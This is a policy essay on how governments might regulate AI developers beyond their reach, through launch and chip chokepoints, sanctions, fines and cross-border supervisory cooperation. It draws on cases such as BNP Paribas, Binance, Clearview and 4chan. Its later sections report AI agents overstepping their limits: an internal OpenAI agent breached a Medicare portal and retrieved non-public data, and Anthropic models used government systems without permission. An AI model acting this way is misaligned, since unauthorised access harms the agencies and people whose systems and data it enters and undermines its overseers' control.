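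Liability also discourages states from becoming havens. Under the treaties, every launching state can be liable for damage a satellite causes, and moving the registration doesn't end that liability. Liberia takes on no comparable risk when it registers a tanker. But a very poor state might accept the registration fees and assume nobody could collect damages from it.

Some companies have already looked for countries that would claim radio frequencies or orbital positions for them. Around 1990 Tonga claimed 16 positions for communications satellites, planning to lease them out, but had to settle for fewer after satellite operators protested. In 2021 Rwanda filed for a constellation of more than 300,000 satellites linked to the American entrepreneur Greg Wyler. Such claims cost little, and most of the satellites may never exist.

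### A port for satellites

No inspector can board an orbiting data centre, so a regulator has to rely on what the operator needs from the ground.

| What the operator needs | Who can refuse it | How often the operator needs it | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launches | The state where the rocket takes off | For each new or replacement satellite | Other countries also launch rockets |
| AI chips | The United States, for most advanced chips | For each new or replacement satellite | Chips already in orbit keep working |
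| Radio spectrum | The state that licenses the operator | Throughout the satellite's life | Laser links need no radio licence |
| Ground stations | Each state that hosts one | Whenever data goes up or down | Data can land in another country |
| Customers | Each state where they live | Constantly | Models for internal use have none |

Launch is the strongest of these for now. Forethought considers Starship the only near-term route to large-scale orbital computing, and puts rivals three to five years behind. Starcloud, which raised $250 million in 2026, will have trouble booking launches once SpaceX retires its Falcon 9 rocket in 2028, according to Dina (2026), in *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres*. An operator also needs further launches to maintain capacity. In Forethought's model, 9% of an orbital data centre's compute fails each year and nobody can repair it, so about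 62% would still work after five years. If a government refused further launches, the data centre's capacity would therefore shrink, though slowly.

The American government could use its launch and spectrum licences to require reports on the largest computing jobs, but the existing licence conditions have other purposes. SpaceX must tell the FCC twice a year how many satellites it has deployed and removed. CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX's Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* also mentions limits on spectrum use and safeguards against interference. None of these conditions would reveal who was renting the chips. The FCC may also lack the legal power to set AI safety rules, in which case Congress would have to act.

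Export controls also have a gap. American rules don't treat launching something into space as an export, although transferring control of a satellite to a Chinese company generally is one. A Chinese developer that only rented computing power on an American satellite would probably fall outside the remote access rule, as it would if it rented from a data centre in Texas.

SpaceX owns the rocket, the satellites and the AI developer xAI, so a launch rule that relied on it to check customers would have it checking its competitors and itself. The United States could supervise SpaceX directly because the company's headquarters, factories and main launch sites are on American soil, but other countries could not. If SpaceX ran a dangerous model in orbit for its own staff, the EU could complain to the United States under Article VI, but it could not detain a satellite as it could a ship.

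## Punishing those who stay out of reach

If a developer has no office, money or machines in a country, that country has nothing to seize. It can still make others stop dealing with the developer. It can forbid its banks to move the developer's money, forbid its companies to supply the developer, and threaten foreigners who keep doing business with the developer. It can also turn the developer's managers away at the border.

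Governments call these measures sanctions. A primary sanction applies to the sanctioning state's own citizens and companies, and to dealings that pass through its territory. A secondary sanction penalises a foreign person for dealing with a sanctioned party, even if the dealing has no link to the sanctioning state. Suppose the United States sanctioned a developer in a small haven. Primary sanctions would stop an American bank from paying the developer. Under secondary sanctions, a Turkish bank that paid the developer in Turkish lira could lose its accounts in New York. The Turkish bank could still choose to make the payments, but few banks would give up access to dollars for one customer.

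### Dollars through New York

When a bank in Paris sends dollars to a bank in Khartoum, the payment usually passes through accounts at banks in the United States. This gives American prosecutors jurisdiction over a payment between two foreign banks. BNP Paribas, France's largest bank, moved more than $8.8 billion this way between 2004 and 2012 for Sudanese, Cuban and Iranian clients under American sanctions. The governor of the Bank of France said the payments had broken no French or European rule. BNP Paribas still pleaded guilty in 2014. It forfeited $8.83 billion and paid a $140 million fine, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas Sentenced for Conspiring to Violate the International Emergency Economic Powers*.

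BNP Paribas forfeited about as much money as it had moved. If it earned 1% on the payments, or $88 million, the penalty was roughly 100 times its gain, and a 1% chance of punishment would have been enough to make the business unprofitable on average. New York's financial regulator also made the bank part with 13 employees, including its chief operating officer, and suspend dollar clearing for a year in the business lines most involved. Permanently losing all dollar clearing would have hurt an international bank far more than any fine, which probably explains why BNP Paribas accepted such a large one.

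### The exchange with no headquarters

Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, tried harder to stay out of reach. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, said for years that it had no headquarters. It was registered in the Cayman Islands (Shearman & Sterling, *Historic Penalties For Cryptocurrency Exchange's AML-Related Violations*, 2023).

American prosecutors could charge Binance without finding its headquarters because it had more customers in the United States than in any other country. Binance announced in 2019 that it would block American customers, but the U.S. Department of Justice's *Binance and CEO Plead Guilty to Federal Charges in $4B Resolution* describes how executives planned to help the most valuable ones open new accounts through offshore companies. Staff phoned American customers and encouraged them to provide information suggesting they were somewhere else. An AI developer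 could similarly announce that it had left a market while quietly keeping its largest clients there.

Binance pleaded guilty in November 2023 and agreed to pay $4.3 billion, after making over $1.6 billion in profit from American users. On those figures alone, a company would have expected to profit from breaking the law if it put its chance of punishment below about 37%, so the penalty was a much weaker deterrent than BNP Paribas's.

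Zhao also pleaded guilty and resigned. He surrendered even though he lived in the United Arab Emirates, which has no extradition treaty with the United States, as The Peak's *C ya, CZ* points out. Presumably he didn't want to spend his life avoiding countries that might extradite him, and his stake in Binance was worth more if the company could settle and keep operating. He served four months in prison, and President Trump pardoned him in October 2025.

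### Fines that nobody pays

BNP Paribas needed American banks and Binance wanted American customers. Regulators have done much worse against companies that needed nothing from them.

Clearview AI is an American company that collects photographs of faces from the internet and sells a facial recognition service, mainly to police forces. Between 2022 and 2024, data protection authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands imposed penalties on it totalling about €95 million. Clearview has no office in the EU and has not paid. The Dutch authority said it was investigating whether it could hold the company's directors personally responsible. In October 2025 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers, who could then face arrest if they travelled to Europe.

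The UK's Information Commissioner fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022. A tribunal held that the Commissioner had no jurisdiction, but the Upper Tribunal largely reversed that decision in October 2025. It found that Clearview's work was related to monitoring the behaviour of UK residents, and that serving foreign police forces did not put the company beyond UK law, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). This precedent helps regulators claim jurisdiction over a company with no British customers if its product affects people in Britain.

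The ruling did not lead to payment of the fine. The tribunal sent the case back for a decision on the fine itself, and in December Clearview got permission to appeal. 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief* noted that almost three and a half years had passed since the fine without a decision on the merits. The appeal had not yet been heard in March 2026, according to Ashfords' *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026).

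Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, has had similar trouble with 4chan, an American discussion site. Reason's *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court* (2026) reports that 4chan says it has no presence or infrastructure outside the US, but told advertisers that 7% of its 20 million monthly visitors (about 1.4 million people) were British. Ofcom fined the site £20,000 in October 2025 for ignoring requests for information, and another £520,000 in March 2026, mostly for failing to keep children away from pornography. The daily penalties listed in Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025) could bring the total to £594,000. City AM's *'Here's a picture of a hamster'* describes the site's response.

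4chan sued Ofcom in Washington, and a federal judge dismissed the case on 15 September 2026 (Curcio, 2026, *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*). The judge held that Ofcom, as part of a foreign state, was immune from the suit, and that 4chan had tried to use American courts as "a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield". But the judge added that American courts generally decline to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution, and needn't enforce foreign penalties in any case. The second point matters more for AI, because a foreign regulator might be unable to collect a fine for skipping a safety test in the United States, even if the fine had nothing to do with free speech.

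4chan is an extreme case, but not the only one. Griffiths (2026), who runs Ofcom's online safety work, told a parliamentary committee in *Online Safety Act* that Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth over £7 million in total. Two providers had paid a total of £135,000, less than 2% of that amount. Griffiths said that collecting a fine is fairly simple if the company has British assets. Otherwise, Ofcom may need help from foreign police and private investigators to find out who owns the site, and then a foreign court has to recognise the British judgment.

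The law can still work when fines go unpaid. Four of the sites have blocked British visitors and three have changed nothing, according to an account of Ofcom's testimony reproduced in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026). A pornography site that Ofcom (2026) fined £730,000 that September introduced age checks. Byrne (2026) writes in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* that only four of roughly 200 American platforms Ofcom contacted had refused to cooperate. As 4chan's lawyer, Byrne has no reason to flatter Ofcom, but the platforms that didn't refuse may still have done little.

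When a website blocks British visitors, Ofcom has partly succeeded, because its job is to protect people in Britain. The same block would achieve nothing for an AI regulator worried about a dangerous model, because the model could still escape or help somebody carry out a cyberattack on Britain.

Ofcom can also ask a court to order payment companies, advertisers and internet providers to stop serving a site in the UK. At present it can do so only while the site is breaking its duties, so an unpaid fine alone is not enough. Griffiths suggested that Parliament change this and also allow orders that automatically extend to copies of a blocked site.

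### How goods still reach Russia

Sanctions on Russia provide the best recent evidence on evasion. After the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the EU and their allies banned exports of chips, machine tools and many other goods to Russia. Exports of the same goods to Armenia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Turkey soon rose sharply. In January 2024 the KSE Institute, a Ukrainian research centre, reported that Russia had imported $8.8 billion of "battlefield goods", which its army needs for weapons, in the first ten months of 2023. This was only 10% below the level before the sanctions. Much of the supply came through China, Hong Kong and Turkey.

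That figure makes the controls look weaker than they were, because it measures money rather than goods. If prices had risen by 50%, a 10% drop in Russia's spending would have meant 40% fewer goods. Researchers at the Bank of Finland later found that China's prices for export-controlled goods rose by 87% for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024, but by only 9% for buyers elsewhere. At those prices, a Russian factory's money bought a little under 60% of what it would have bought at the prices others paid. The sanctions made these goods much more expensive, but a government at war was willing to pay.

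In December 2023 President Biden threatened foreign banks with secondary sanctions if they handled payments for Russia's arms industry. Turkish exports to Russia fell by about a third in the first quarter of 2024, and Chinese exports to Russia were about 16% lower that March than a year earlier. Many banks had refused the payments. The effect was much larger than officials could have achieved by pursuing thousands of small exporters. But Chinese exports recovered later in the year, as traders found smaller banks and middlemen with little American business to lose.

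In 2012 the United States cut off China's Bank of Kunlun from its financial system for dealing with Iranian banks. Kunlun had few other American interests, and it went on to handle much of China's trade with Iran. Once a government has punished an intermediary as severely as it can, the intermediary becomes a safe partner for others under that government's sanctions.

### The shadow fleet

Russia found a similar way around the cap on its oil price. From December 2022, Western companies could ship or insure Russian crude only if it sold for $60 a barrel or less. The G7 countries expected this to work because insurers based mostly there covered about 90% of the world's ocean-going ships. Russia and its traders responded by spending about $10 billion on old tankers, often bought through companies with hidden owners, and insuring them elsewhere. The KSE Institute estimates that this shadow fleet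 carried 2.4 million barrels a day in June 2022 and 4.1 million in June 2024, about 70% of Russia's seaborne oil exports.

The fleet was probably a good investment. If it raised the price of 4.1 million barrels a day by $10 each, it would bring in an extra $15 billion a year and cover its purchase price in about eight months, ignoring running costs. A developer choosing between following safety rules and accepting an inferior supply of chips would make a similar calculation.

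Governments then went after the ships. The EU had barred nearly 600 tankers from its ports and services by the end of 2025, and it lowered its cap to $44.10 in February 2026. In January 2026 the French navy boarded a tanker from Murmansk that it suspected of flying a false flag. Tankers are large and have to sail past a coast, so governments can identify each one and add it to a list. Data centres are even easier to list because they don't move.

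### Obeying one law and breaking another

Other governments sometimes order companies to ignore foreign sanctions. The EU's blocking statute of 1996 forbids European companies from complying with certain American laws, and the EU extended it in 2018 when the United States restored its sanctions on Iran. That November, Telekom Deutschland ended its contracts with the German branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian bank on the American sanctions list. Bank Melli sued. Telekom's parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States, whereas the maximum German fine for breaking the statute was €500,000.

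The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that a company may normally end a contract without giving reasons. If the evidence suggests that the company was obeying American sanctions, it must prove that it had another reason. But a court must also consider how much the company would lose by keeping the customer. The ruling made it riskier for companies to tell customers in writing that they were leaving because of US sanctions. Most companies had already stopped dealing with Iran by then. European governments also set up INSTEX, a payment channel for trade with Iran, which completed one transaction before they closed it in 2023.

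China has attached heavier penalties to its own rules. Regulations of April 2026 forbid any organisation or individual to carry out or assist measures that Beijing considers unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction. Companies that break them could face fines, cancelled visas, frozen assets and limits on trade and investment, according to Российская газета's *Как Китай расширяет комплекс мер по противодействию западным санкциям* (2026). China has already used the regulations twice against the EU. In May the Justice Ministry objected to an EU investigation of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. In August it forbade anyone to help with an investigation of JD.com's takeover of a German retailer, according to Xinhua's *China to bolster opening up with better legal framework for foreign-related affairs* (2026).

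If the EU ordered a European cloud company with a large business in China to cut off a Chinese developer, and China forbade it to comply, the company would probably obey whichever government could cost it more money. It could also sell one of the two businesses, or let the developer's contract run out and give a commercial reason, as companies have learned to do under the blocking statute.

The United States, which uses extraterritorial sanctions more than any other country, has also begun to resist foreign rules. In December 2025 it barred five Europeans from entering the country, including Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused Europeans of "egregious acts of extraterritorial censorship" (Fortune, 2025). France's foreign minister replied that the law had no extraterritorial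 reach, according to PBS.

Congress is considering a wider measure, the GRANITE Act, which would stop American courts from enforcing foreign judgments, fines or orders based on foreign censorship laws (R Street Institute, *How the GRANITE Act Fights Foreign Censorship of Americans*, 2026). Americans could sue a foreign regulator for a ruling that its demand was unenforceable, but could not claim damages (Alexandersson, *GRANITE ACT*, 2026). The bill would help small sites like 4chan more than large platforms, because most large platforms have European subsidiaries that the EU can still fine. Congress had not passed the bill by mid-November, when Inserra was still arguing for it (*The GRANITE Act*, 2026).

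The bill might also affect AI rules. An order to stop a chatbot from answering certain questions could well count as censorship, while a duty to report large training runs probably wouldn't. A foreign regulator wanting to collect from an American developer would be wise to keep the two kinds of rule in separate laws.

### Wearing out a chokepoint

Sanctions work best where most of the world depends on a service that one state controls. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described this in a 2019 article, *Weaponized Interdependence*. Global networks for payments and data tend to grow around a few hubs, because each new user gains most by joining the hub that others already use. A state with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it or shut others out. But each time it does so, it gives others a reason to build alternatives to the hub. By this argument, a government that uses its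 leverage in minor disputes will have less of it for serious ones.

The dollar is a good test, because the United States has used it this way for decades. Its share of the world's official currency reserves fell from about 71% in 1999 to about 57% in 2025, but the decline began long before the largest sanctions, and much of the money went into the currencies of American allies such as Canada and Australia. In foreign exchange trading, the dollar was on one side of 89% of trades in April 2025, up slightly from April 2022. CIPS, China's payment system for the yuan, handled about 175 trillion yuan ($24 trillion) in 2024, an amount the main private clearing system for dollars handles in under three weeks.

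Before the war, Russia received more than 80% of its export payments in dollars, euros and other Western currencies. By late 2024 that share had fallen below 20%. The dollar has kept its position worldwide, but the country that American sanctions hit hardest now relies on it far less. A second round of financial sanctions would therefore achieve very little against a company that has already learned to operate without dollars.

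AI chips seem easier to replace than the dollar, because one determined country can build a chip industry but can't make other countries adopt its currency. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, from early 2025, described faster Chinese self-reliance as a drawback that Washington had already accepted. It cited a report that SMIC, which makes Huawei's AI chips, had raised the share that were usable from 20% to 40% within a year. Japan and the Netherlands still let their companies service machines installed in Chinese factories, partly because they thought Chinese engineers would otherwise quickly take over the work. In October 2025 Nvidia's chief executive said its share of the Chinese market for advanced chips had fallen from 95% to zero. Beijing contributed to that fall by discouraging Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's products.

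China would have tried to build its own chip industry even without the controls on AI chips, since it announced plans for one in 2015, seven years before they began. In 2026 it was still far behind. The controls also made the attempt harder, because Huawei depended on advanced memory chips from South Korea when Washington restricted their sale to China in December 2024. Rhodium Group notes that reports of the memory restrictions came out six months early, which gave Huawei time to stockpile the chips. Using a chokepoint slowly and predictably may therefore be worse than using it suddenly or not at all.

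The best reply to Farrell and Newman's warning is that leverage is worth nothing if it is never used. Suppose the United States could expect to control the supply of AI chips for 15 years if it never restricted them, and for eight if it did. Using that control for eight years would be worth more than holding it unused for 15 if the most dangerous models were likely to come early. The argument is much weaker for routine matters, because a government that cut off chips over late paperwork would speed up the shift to other suppliers and gain very little.

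### A developer with no customers here

Suppose a developer has its staff and company in a haven, rents its chips in a third country, and sells nothing in the state that wants to regulate it. A fine would probably go unpaid, like Clearview's. The developer would lose nothing if the state excluded it from the market or ordered its website blocked.

Pressure on the developer's cloud provider would be far more effective. If the provider earns $20 million a year from the developer and $2 billion in the regulating state, it should drop the developer once it sees more than a 1% chance of losing its business in that state for a year. The developer would immediately lose its computing power and have to find another provider with enough free chips, and every large provider would face the same choice. The developer could turn to a provider that the state has already cut off, the equivalent of the Bank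 of Kunlun, but such a provider would have trouble getting new chips. If the developer owns its chips, a ban on selling it more would hurt it more slowly, as its hardware aged and its rivals bought better machines.

Financial sanctions could be surprisingly effective against these developers. A developer that keeps its model to itself has no sales, so it has to pay for chips and staff with investors' money. Few investment funds would put billions into a company if they risked losing their own access to American banks. This threat would not affect a developer funded by a government or a very rich founder.

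A state can also act against the people in charge. An arrest warrant or a travel ban would matter to managers who want to attend conferences, visit their families or later work for another company, and most AI researchers could find good jobs elsewhere. Zhao's surrender suggests that even a billionaire in a country with no extradition treaty may prefer to settle. States should reserve these measures for managers who knowingly broke a serious rule, since ordinary engineers may not know where their employer has legal duties.

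Only a few governments could make most of these threats. The United States has the dollar, the chips and the largest cloud companies. The EU has a large market, and the Netherlands makes machines that advanced chip factories need. A country like Chile could do little more than bar the developer's managers from entering, unless larger states agreed to act on its complaint.

Secondary sanctions over a missed safety test would also seem excessive to most allies and invite the kind of blocking rules that China now has. Such sanctions make more sense against a developer that refuses all inspection of a model that could cause mass harm. The state imposing them should then say exactly what the developer has to do to get off the sanctions list. BNP Paribas and Binance paid their penalties because they could stay in business afterwards, while a developer that expects to remain on the list whatever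 it does has no reason to let inspectors in.

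## Getting foreign regulators to help

A country that sanctions a developer abroad may still not know what the developer is doing. The training logs may be on a server in one foreign country, and the engineers who could explain them may live in another. A government can't send its own inspectors to either country without permission, so it needs local regulators to inspect sites, collect documents, question witnesses and report accidents quickly. Bank supervisors, securities regulators and prosecutors have all had to arrange this kind of help, often after a scandal.

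### A bank that nobody supervised as a whole

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) had a holding company in Luxembourg, two main banks registered in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, and senior managers in London. Until 1987, different accounting firms audited the two banks, so neither firm saw the whole business. BCCI secretly took control of American banks through nominees and sham loans. The Federal Reserve detected money laundering at BCCI's American offices in 1987 and 1988, but it had no power over the rest of the group. Luxembourg was formally responsible for the group, although almost all the business was elsewhere.

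Regulators closed most of BCCI's operations on 5 July 1991, after its auditors reported massive fraud. English lawyers estimated that the closure endangered $8.7 billion of international trade, because exporters relied on the bank to handle payments.

A principle that might have prevented this already existed. The IMF (1996) traces it to 1975, when the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from rich countries, made a bank's home country responsible for supervising its worldwide business. This is called consolidated supervision, because the supervisor treats all the companies in the group as one. But the principle was only a recommendation. After BCCI failed, the Basel Committee's *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992) set out four rules that members expected one another to follow:

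1. **A capable home supervisor.** One authority supervises the whole group. It must receive figures on the group's global business, check that they are reliable, and be able to forbid company structures that hinder supervision.
2. **Two consents.** A bank needs permission from both its home country and the host country before it opens an office abroad.
3. **Access to information.** The home supervisor can gather information from the bank's foreign offices, including by inspecting them.
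4. **Refusal.** A host country that finds any of this missing can restrict the bank or keep it out.

Because host countries could refuse banks that were badly supervised at home, banks had a reason to want a good home supervisor. A host could still admit a badly supervised bank, but only if the host supervised the local offices itself.

Alford argued in *Basle Committee minimum standards* (1992) that the rules did little to improve regulation and left gaps that banks could exploit. *International Banking*, a report by the investigative arm of Congress, noted that coordination between supervisors was purely voluntary. National laws made up for some of these weaknesses. An American law of 1991 generally barred new offices of foreign banks unless a home authority supervised the whole group. In 1995 the EU required banks to keep their head office in the country where they were registered, which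 ruled out BCCI's arrangement of being registered in Luxembourg but managed from London. The Basel Committee also helped draw up standard procedures for inspections abroad in *The Supervision of Cross-Border Banking*, which supervisors from 140 countries endorsed, according to its *History of the Basel Committee*.

Consolidated supervision still fails if the home authority is too small for the job. The Icelandic bank Landsbanki took more than £4 billion in deposits from British savers through internet accounts called Icesave. Iceland was responsible for supervising the bank. When the bank collapsed in 2008, the British government had to repay the savers.

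An AI developer can be spread across countries, as BCCI was. Suppose again that its staff are in country A, its parent company is registered in B, its rented chips are in C and its users are in D. C's regulator can inspect the data centre and D's can test the chatbot, but neither can add up everything the developer has trained. Under the Basel rules, A would supervise the whole group, because the managers work there. B would be a poor choice of supervisor for the same reason Luxembourg was. C would refuse to let the developer rent large amounts of compute unless A was supervising the group properly.

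### What securities regulators must be able to provide

If somebody buys shares in an American company through a Swiss account the day before a takeover, the American regulator can see the trade but not who owns the account. Since 2002 regulators have been able to ask each other for such details under a memorandum drawn up by the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO).

Members must be able to share the names of beneficial owners, transaction records, and bank and brokerage records, according to Investment Executive's *Six more countries join fight against cross border market misconduct*. Domestic bank secrecy laws can't prevent this. A member also can't refuse just because the conduct is legal in its own country. An AI memorandum would need the same rule, because a haven with light rules will often have no law against what the developer did.

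IOSCO screens applicants before they join, which the G20 did not do when it asked havens to sign 12 tax treaties each. Other regulators check whether the applicant's laws allow it to obtain and share the information. A-Team Insight's *Six Further Jurisdictions to Join IOSCO's Fight* describes how IOSCO listed full signatories in Appendix A and other regulators in Appendix B, usually because their laws had to change before they could qualify. CMS's *IOSCO* (2013) reports that IOSCO passed a resolution in 2013 to press regulators that still lacked full status by gradually reducing their influence over its key decisions.

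The memorandum had eight signatories in its first year and 129 by October 2022, when IOSCO (2022) reported more than 5,500 cross-border requests for information. A stronger version, introduced in 2017, covers audit papers, phone and internet records, and compulsory interviews, according to the SFC's *IOSCO EMMOU*. Far fewer regulators have the powers it requires. Three more signed in May 2025, bringing the total to 30, according to Mondo Visione's *Securities Commission Malaysia Signs IOSCO's Enhanced Multilateral MOU* (2025).

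Research suggests that the original memorandum had an effect. Roger Silvers found in a 2020 article that American enforcement against foreign companies listed in the United States increased after their home regulators signed. Mark Lang and colleagues found that foreign investment also rose. Countries signed at different times, which helps separate the effect of signing from worldwide trends. But many of them gave their regulators new powers in order to qualify, so some of the effect may come from better domestic enforcement.

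The memorandum is not a binding treaty. Members can refuse a request on grounds of national interest, and no court can order them to help.

### Chinese audit papers

Some governments forbid their companies to cooperate at all. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Its inspectors work in more than 50 jurisdictions, but China kept them out for years. In the 13 months to September 2021, 15 audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong signed reports for 191 public companies worth about $1.9 trillion, according to the PCAOB.

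Congress responded in 2020 with a law that would penalize the companies rather than their auditors. If China obstructed inspections for three years in a row, the companies' shares could no longer trade on American markets. In August 2022, with one year of obstruction already counted, Chinese regulators signed an agreement to let the inspectors in.

The PCAOB (2022) set three conditions for accepting that the access was complete. It would choose which firms and audits to examine without consulting the Chinese authorities. Its inspectors would see complete audit papers and could keep what they needed, and they could interview anyone who had worked on an audit. More than 30 staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong testing whether China complied. They examined eight audits at two firms, including types of audit that China had previously withheld, and received everything they asked for. In December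 the board withdrew its finding of obstruction, and Congress shortened the period for any future obstruction to two years.

The access helped the board find serious faults in seven of the eight audits, which it reported in 2023. But some companies avoided the new inspections by leaving the New York Stock Exchange. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced their plans to do so.

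The EU could similarly threaten to close its market to AI developers whose governments block inspections. It would have to act much faster than Congress did, since a developer could finish several training runs in three years.

### Evidence on a server abroad

Prosecutors who need data from another country traditionally use mutual legal assistance. They ask the authorities there, who check the request and get a local court to order the company to hand over the data. This takes about ten months on average, according to European Commission figures in ComplexDiscovery's *Seven days out*. A developer could complete two long training runs in that time.

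In 2013 American investigators in a drug case tried to avoid the delay by serving a warrant on Microsoft for a customer's emails, which the company kept in Dublin. Microsoft argued that an American warrant did not apply to data in Ireland, and in 2016 an appeals court agreed. The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018, but Congress settled the question the next month with the CLOUD Act. Under this law, a provider subject to American jurisdiction must produce data it controls, wherever the data is stored, so the law also covers data in American companies' many data centres abroad.

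The CLOUD Act also allows agreements under which foreign authorities can send orders directly to American providers. The United States has such agreements with the UK and Australia. In the first two years of the UK agreement, British authorities sent more than 20,000 requests to American providers, while American authorities sent 63 to British ones. Most of the data was on American companies' servers, so Britain had much more to gain.

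The EU's version is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1543* (2023), known as the e-Evidence Regulation, which lets authorities in one member state order a provider in another to produce data "regardless of the location of the data". It has applied in every member state except Denmark since 18 August 2026, as McCann FitzGerald's *E-Evidence Regulation* explains. Non-EU providers that offer services in the EU must appoint a representative to receive the orders, and can be fined up to 2% of worldwide turnover for ignoring them.

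| Route | Who approves the request | Time to get the data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual legal assistance | Authorities in both countries | About 10 months on average | Too slow for a training run |
| European Investigation Order | Authorities in both member states | Up to 120 days | Works only inside the EU |
| American warrant under the CLOUD Act | An American judge | Set by the court | Needs a provider under American jurisdiction |
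| e-Evidence order | Authorities in the issuing state, sometimes with a check by the provider's state | 10 days, or 8 hours in an emergency | May conflict with American law |

The conflict arises because American law generally forbids providers to give the contents of communications to foreign governments without an agreement, and the EU had no such agreement by August 2026. A provider facing this conflict has ten days to object. If the authorities persist, a court in their own country weighs the competing interests, so an American ban doesn't automatically block a European order.

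The system also started before it was ready. In March the Commission sent warning letters to 22 of the 27 member states because they had not reported fully adopting a companion law, and the secure network for sending orders was still unfinished in August. Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) reports that significant gaps remained in the Netherlands and many other countries on the day the rules took effect.

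A French prosecutor investigating a break-in by an AI agent could probably use such an order to get the agent's logs from a cloud provider. But the regulation covers only criminal proceedings, so the AI Office couldn't use it for an administrative matter such as checking whether a developer had done its safety tests. It would also be little help if the developer offered no service in Europe and ran an internal model on its own servers elsewhere.

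### The network of AI institutes

AI regulators have nothing as strong as the securities regulators' memorandum. The closest thing is a network of government institutes that study and test advanced models. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made the UK its coordinator, according to the UK government.

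AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States. In July 2026 they met in Seoul and completed their first guidance document, which explains how outside evaluators should choose tests, draw out a model's full abilities, and make results comparable. The guidance would help a country that wanted to rely on tests done in another.

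But the network can't order anyone to produce a document or admit an inspector. Most of its members test models only when the developer agrees, although the EU's AI Office has its own powers under the AI Act. Several countries where computation might go, including China, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, also aren't members.

Voluntary testing also depends on the developer's home government. The Trump administration asked OpenAI, Anthropic and other American developers not to give Britain's institute new models before release, then reversed its decision in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph. Britain could have lost its early access even if no developer wanted to withhold it. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, says its own AI institute will use the network to "advocate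 for U.S. interests".

Some pairs of countries have gone further. In the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two governments promise to share information about the risks of advanced models and to explore staff exchanges and coordinated testing. They can send sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand. The announcement sets no deadline for warning the other country about an incident.

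### Eighty-three days

Around dawn on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a web portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed. The agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards, assigned to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. It then got into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

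OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after searching billions of past agent runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an address for cybersecurity tips from the public, and nobody noticed it until the next afternoon. The Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email.

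A duty to report within 72 hours of discovery would have brought the news by 15 August, at least 26 days sooner. During the delay, the flaw stayed open and a criminal could have found it too. A contact office staffed day and night could have saved most of the nine days the news took to move through the Australian government.

The duty would not have shortened the time OpenAI took to find the breach, which was up to 54 days. It could even discourage developers from looking for breaches, because the 72 hours start only when they find one. Regulators could avoid this by also requiring developers to review their agents' activity within, say, a week, and by counting the 72 hours from when a careful developer would have noticed the problem.

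Many cybersecurity laws require the victim to report, which didn't help here because Services Australia didn't know it was a victim. California's SB 53 instead requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days. The Medicare breach probably wouldn't have counted, because it caused no death or injury. The law also lets the state pass reports to the federal government, but doesn't mention foreign governments.

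In October 2026 the White House told AI companies that they must report security incidents, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had used government systems without permission. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) broke the story. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that one of the models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public State Department form. The White House did not specify any penalty for failing to report. Even a strict American rule would inform only the US government, unless US officials had a duty to tell the Australian government.

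On 10 November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review. One is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), although the headline of the Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) suggests that a duty is certain. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the review creates no new duty and sets no start date. The government also plans a dedicated regulator with "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), and expects to introduce legislation in 2027. Australia would still have trouble enforcing such a law against a developer with no Australian office,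 so it would need help from the developer's home regulator.

### Clauses for a first AI memorandum

Regulators could build a first agreement mostly from parts that banks, securities regulators and prosecutors have already tested. It would need at least these clauses:

1. **A lead regulator.** Members agree on one authority to supervise each developer's whole group, normally in the country where its managers work.
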